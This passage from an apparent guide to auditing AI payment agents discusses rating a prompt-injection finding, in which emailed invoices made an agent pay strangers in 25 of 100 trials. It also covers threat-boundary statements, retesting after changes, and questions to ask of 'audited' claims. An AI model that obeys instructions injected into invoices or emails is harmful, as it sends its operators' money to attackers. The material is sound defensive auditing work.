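An attacker who finds this wording will keep using it, so the 1% average no longer matters. The attacker needs 16 successful payments of $5,000 to take the $80,000 available between Friday evening and Monday morning. At a 25% success rate, that would take 64 emails on average, if the attacker waits each day for the cap to reset.

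Certora rates a high-impact finding as medium if its likelihood is low and critical if its likelihood is high. Someone who used the 1% average would choose medium, but critical is the better rating because an attacker could send repeated emails over a weekend for almost no money, and the company has no alerts.

Halborn's numerical scale allows a similar mistake. It multiplies the score by 0.33 for a highly complex attack and by 1 for a simple one. An auditor who treated a low success rate as high complexity would reduce a maximum score of 10 to 3.3, and the rating from critical to low. But an attack that only requires sending the same email again is simple, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Halborn also lowers the score when the damage is reversible. A settled payment shouldn't get that reduction just because the token's issuer might freeze the money.

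Dedaub avoids the problem by rating a flaw critical if any knowledgeable outsider can profitably use it to drain some of the funds. An attack that succeeds 25% of the time clearly meets that test.

A low success rate should reduce a finding's severity when failed attempts are expensive or lead someone to stop the attack. If staff reliably halted the agent after five hostile emails, an attack with a 1% chance of success per email would have about a 5% chance overall. The auditor would have to test the staff's response before relying on it.

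An auditor also shouldn't guess how likely an unexamined component is to fail. Certora found that a compromised Mamo backend could publish a malicious upgrade just before a user's own upgrade and take that user's funds. Moonwell fixed the flaw by letting users specify the version. Certora rated the finding medium and its likelihood "very low", but its report doesn't explain the likelihood rating, and the backend wasn't among the files in scope. If an agent's backend reads email from strangers, the auditor should either test how easily a stranger can manipulate it or write "unknown" for likelihood and rate the finding by its impact.

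The finding for the invoice agent could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An emailed invoice can make the agent pay a stranger |
| What the attacker needs | An email account and the company's email address |
| Trials | 3 of 300 emails succeeded across 30 wordings; 25 of 100 succeeded when the auditor repeated the best wording |
| Worst-case loss | $80,000 between Friday 18:00 and Monday 09:00 |
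| Severity | Critical |
| Fix | The policy engine refuses payments and swaps that send money to unlisted addresses |
| Retest | 100 more emails with the best wording: the model requested 27 payments to a stranger, and the signer signed none |
| Status | Fixed in the policy engine; the model still follows the instruction |

The last two rows separate the wallet's behaviour from the model's. If the report listed the issue only as "fixed", an employee might later remove the recipient check, thinking that the model now resists the attack.

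### A threat-boundary statement, vague and precise

Suppose that by the end of the audit, the company has replaced the leaked credential and added the recipient check, a minimum output for swaps and a limit on network fees. It has kept the exchange's unlimited allowance, the signing service still enforces no spending rules, and one employee can still change the policy settings alone.

A vague statement might say:

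> The auditor tested the company's AI payment agent and found it secure against prompt injection. Strict spending limits protect the funds, and secure hardware protects the key. The company has addressed all critical findings.

A precise statement would be longer:

> The auditor examined the invoice agent as it ran on 1 March, in the versions listed in the appendix. The company supplied the model's version, which the provider has not confirmed. The audit covered an attacker who can email the company, alter the router's responses, control the connector or trade against the company's swaps. It assumed that the cloud provider protects the private key and that Circle does not misuse its control of the USDC contract. The auditor did not examine the provider's model, the router's servers or the exchange's code. In the final tests, the policy engine refused every payment to an address outside the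 list of ten suppliers, and every request for an allowance. A manipulated agent can still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, up to $20,000 per calendar day and $80,000 between Friday 18:00 and Monday 09:00. Price manipulation can cost up to $50 on each $5,000 swap. Three findings remain open: anyone who takes over the policy engine's server can take $250,000, any one employee who can edit the policy settings can take the same amount, and the exchange's contract can take 200,000 USDC. The auditor sent 400 hostile emails in 30 wordings before the recipient check and 100 in one wording after it. This statement expires on 1 September, or earlier if the company makes any of the changes listed in the appendix.

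| Vague wording | What it could lead a reader to believe | What the precise version says |
|---|---|---|
| "AI payment agent" | The auditor examined every part, and nothing has changed since | The parts examined, the parts left out and the date |
| "Secure against prompt injection" | The model ignores hostile instructions | The engine refuses certain payments, and other losses remain possible |
| "Strict spending limits protect the funds" | The most the company can lose is one day's cap | The daily and weekend losses, and three ways around the caps |
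| "Secure hardware protects the key" | Nobody else can get a signature | The server's credential can still empty the wallet |
| "Addressed all critical findings" | The company has fixed everything serious | Three open findings, with amounts |
| No expiry date | The result will still apply next year | A date and a list of changes |

Publishing the open findings could show a thief which server to attack. The auditor can give the company the full statement first and agree on a date for the public one. If the company needs a public statement before it fixes the problems, the auditor can leave out the server and say that one unresolved weakness could lead to the loss of the whole $250,000.

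### When the report stops applying

Halborn recommends a new assessment within six months or immediately after any material change, whichever comes first. A contract's owner usually knows when its code changes, but an agent has more parts that can change, and outside companies control some of them. The report should therefore specify which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
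|---|---|
| New model, or a different router | Injection trials on every channel, including stored memory |
| Edited prompt or email template | All saved hostile emails, plus some new ones |
| New or updated tool, skill or package | Its permissions, the transactions it builds and the injection trials that involve it |
| Different cap, approval threshold or recipient rule | The tests at and just above each limit, and the loss calculation |
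| New code at the exchange or another permitted contract | A review of that code, and the state-drift tests |
| New signing service, credential or administrator | The search for copies, the direct signing request and the stop drill |

The auditor can define in advance which routine changes leave the report valid, so that the company doesn't need a new audit each time it adds a supplier. For example, if the company requires two people to approve each new supplier address, adding one with both approvals could leave the report valid.

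A program can compare the live system with the recorded hashes each day and alert someone when they differ. It can't detect a change inside the provider's model or the router, so the report also needs an expiry date.

### What to ask a project that calls its agent "audited"

The word "audit" can describe very different work. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *agentic-wallet* (2026) is a one-page result, labelled "Audited", "Pass" and "SAFE", for a skill that connects agents to Coinbase's wallet software. The analysis covers the skill's commands, input checks and downloads, but not spending limits, key storage or how a model responds to hostile text. It notes that the skill downloads and runs code from a public registry, and accepts this as the standard way to use the wallet software. Trail of Bits says it recently bypassed all three scanners built into the directory that hosts this result, so a pass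 there is weak evidence of safety even for the skill itself.

Nethermind is more careful, stating that its automated scanner's report is not a security audit and that calling a project "audited by Nethermind" because of the report would be false and misleading.

A buyer or user can ask the project:

1. Can I read the full report, and who wrote it?
2. Did the auditors examine the model, prompt, tools, policy engine, signer and contracts, or only some of these?
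3. Do the versions in the report match what is running now?
4. How many hostile inputs did the auditors try, in how many distinct forms, and how often did the agent request or make a harmful payment?
5. How much money could leave over a weekend if the model did whatever an attacker wanted?
6. How much could someone take with the signing credential, or through an existing allowance?
7. Which findings are still open, including any you have acknowledged or accepted?
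8. Who can change the limits, and can one person do it alone?
9. Which changes would make you repeat the tests?

If someone can ask only one question, the weekend-loss question is the most useful, because to answer it the project has to know its own limits and how quickly it could stop the agent. A project that answers "our contracts are audited" probably hasn't calculated that loss.

### The auditor's case for a limited scope

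Auditors have good reasons to exclude parts of a system. Halborn assigned one engineer to Mamo's contracts for four days. Examining a model, a router and a cloud account in the same four days would have left less time for each contract. A specialist in contract code may also be the wrong person to test a language model.

Dedaub says it can typically check whether software works correctly only if the client supplies a complete, unambiguous description of the correct behaviour. "Pay our bills" isn't such a description, so an auditor can't certify that the invoice agent will always pay bills correctly. The auditor can test narrower claims, such as whether money can reach an unlisted address.

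A daily cap of $20,000 is partly a business decision, so an auditor can reasonably decline to judge whether it is sensible. The auditor should still report the cap and the resulting loss, since reporting them doesn't require an opinion about the company's business.

Several limited audits can cover an agent well if someone checks for gaps between them. A contract auditor might assume that the company protects its signing credential, while a cloud auditor assumes that the wallet enforces the spending caps. Both reports could be accurate, and a thief with the credential could still take $250,000. The company should give one person the authority map and have them match each row to a report that covers it.

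The auditor has less control over what the client says afterwards. One possible remedy, suggested by Nethermind's rule about its name, is a contract that requires the client to link to the threat-boundary statement wherever it calls the agent "audited".
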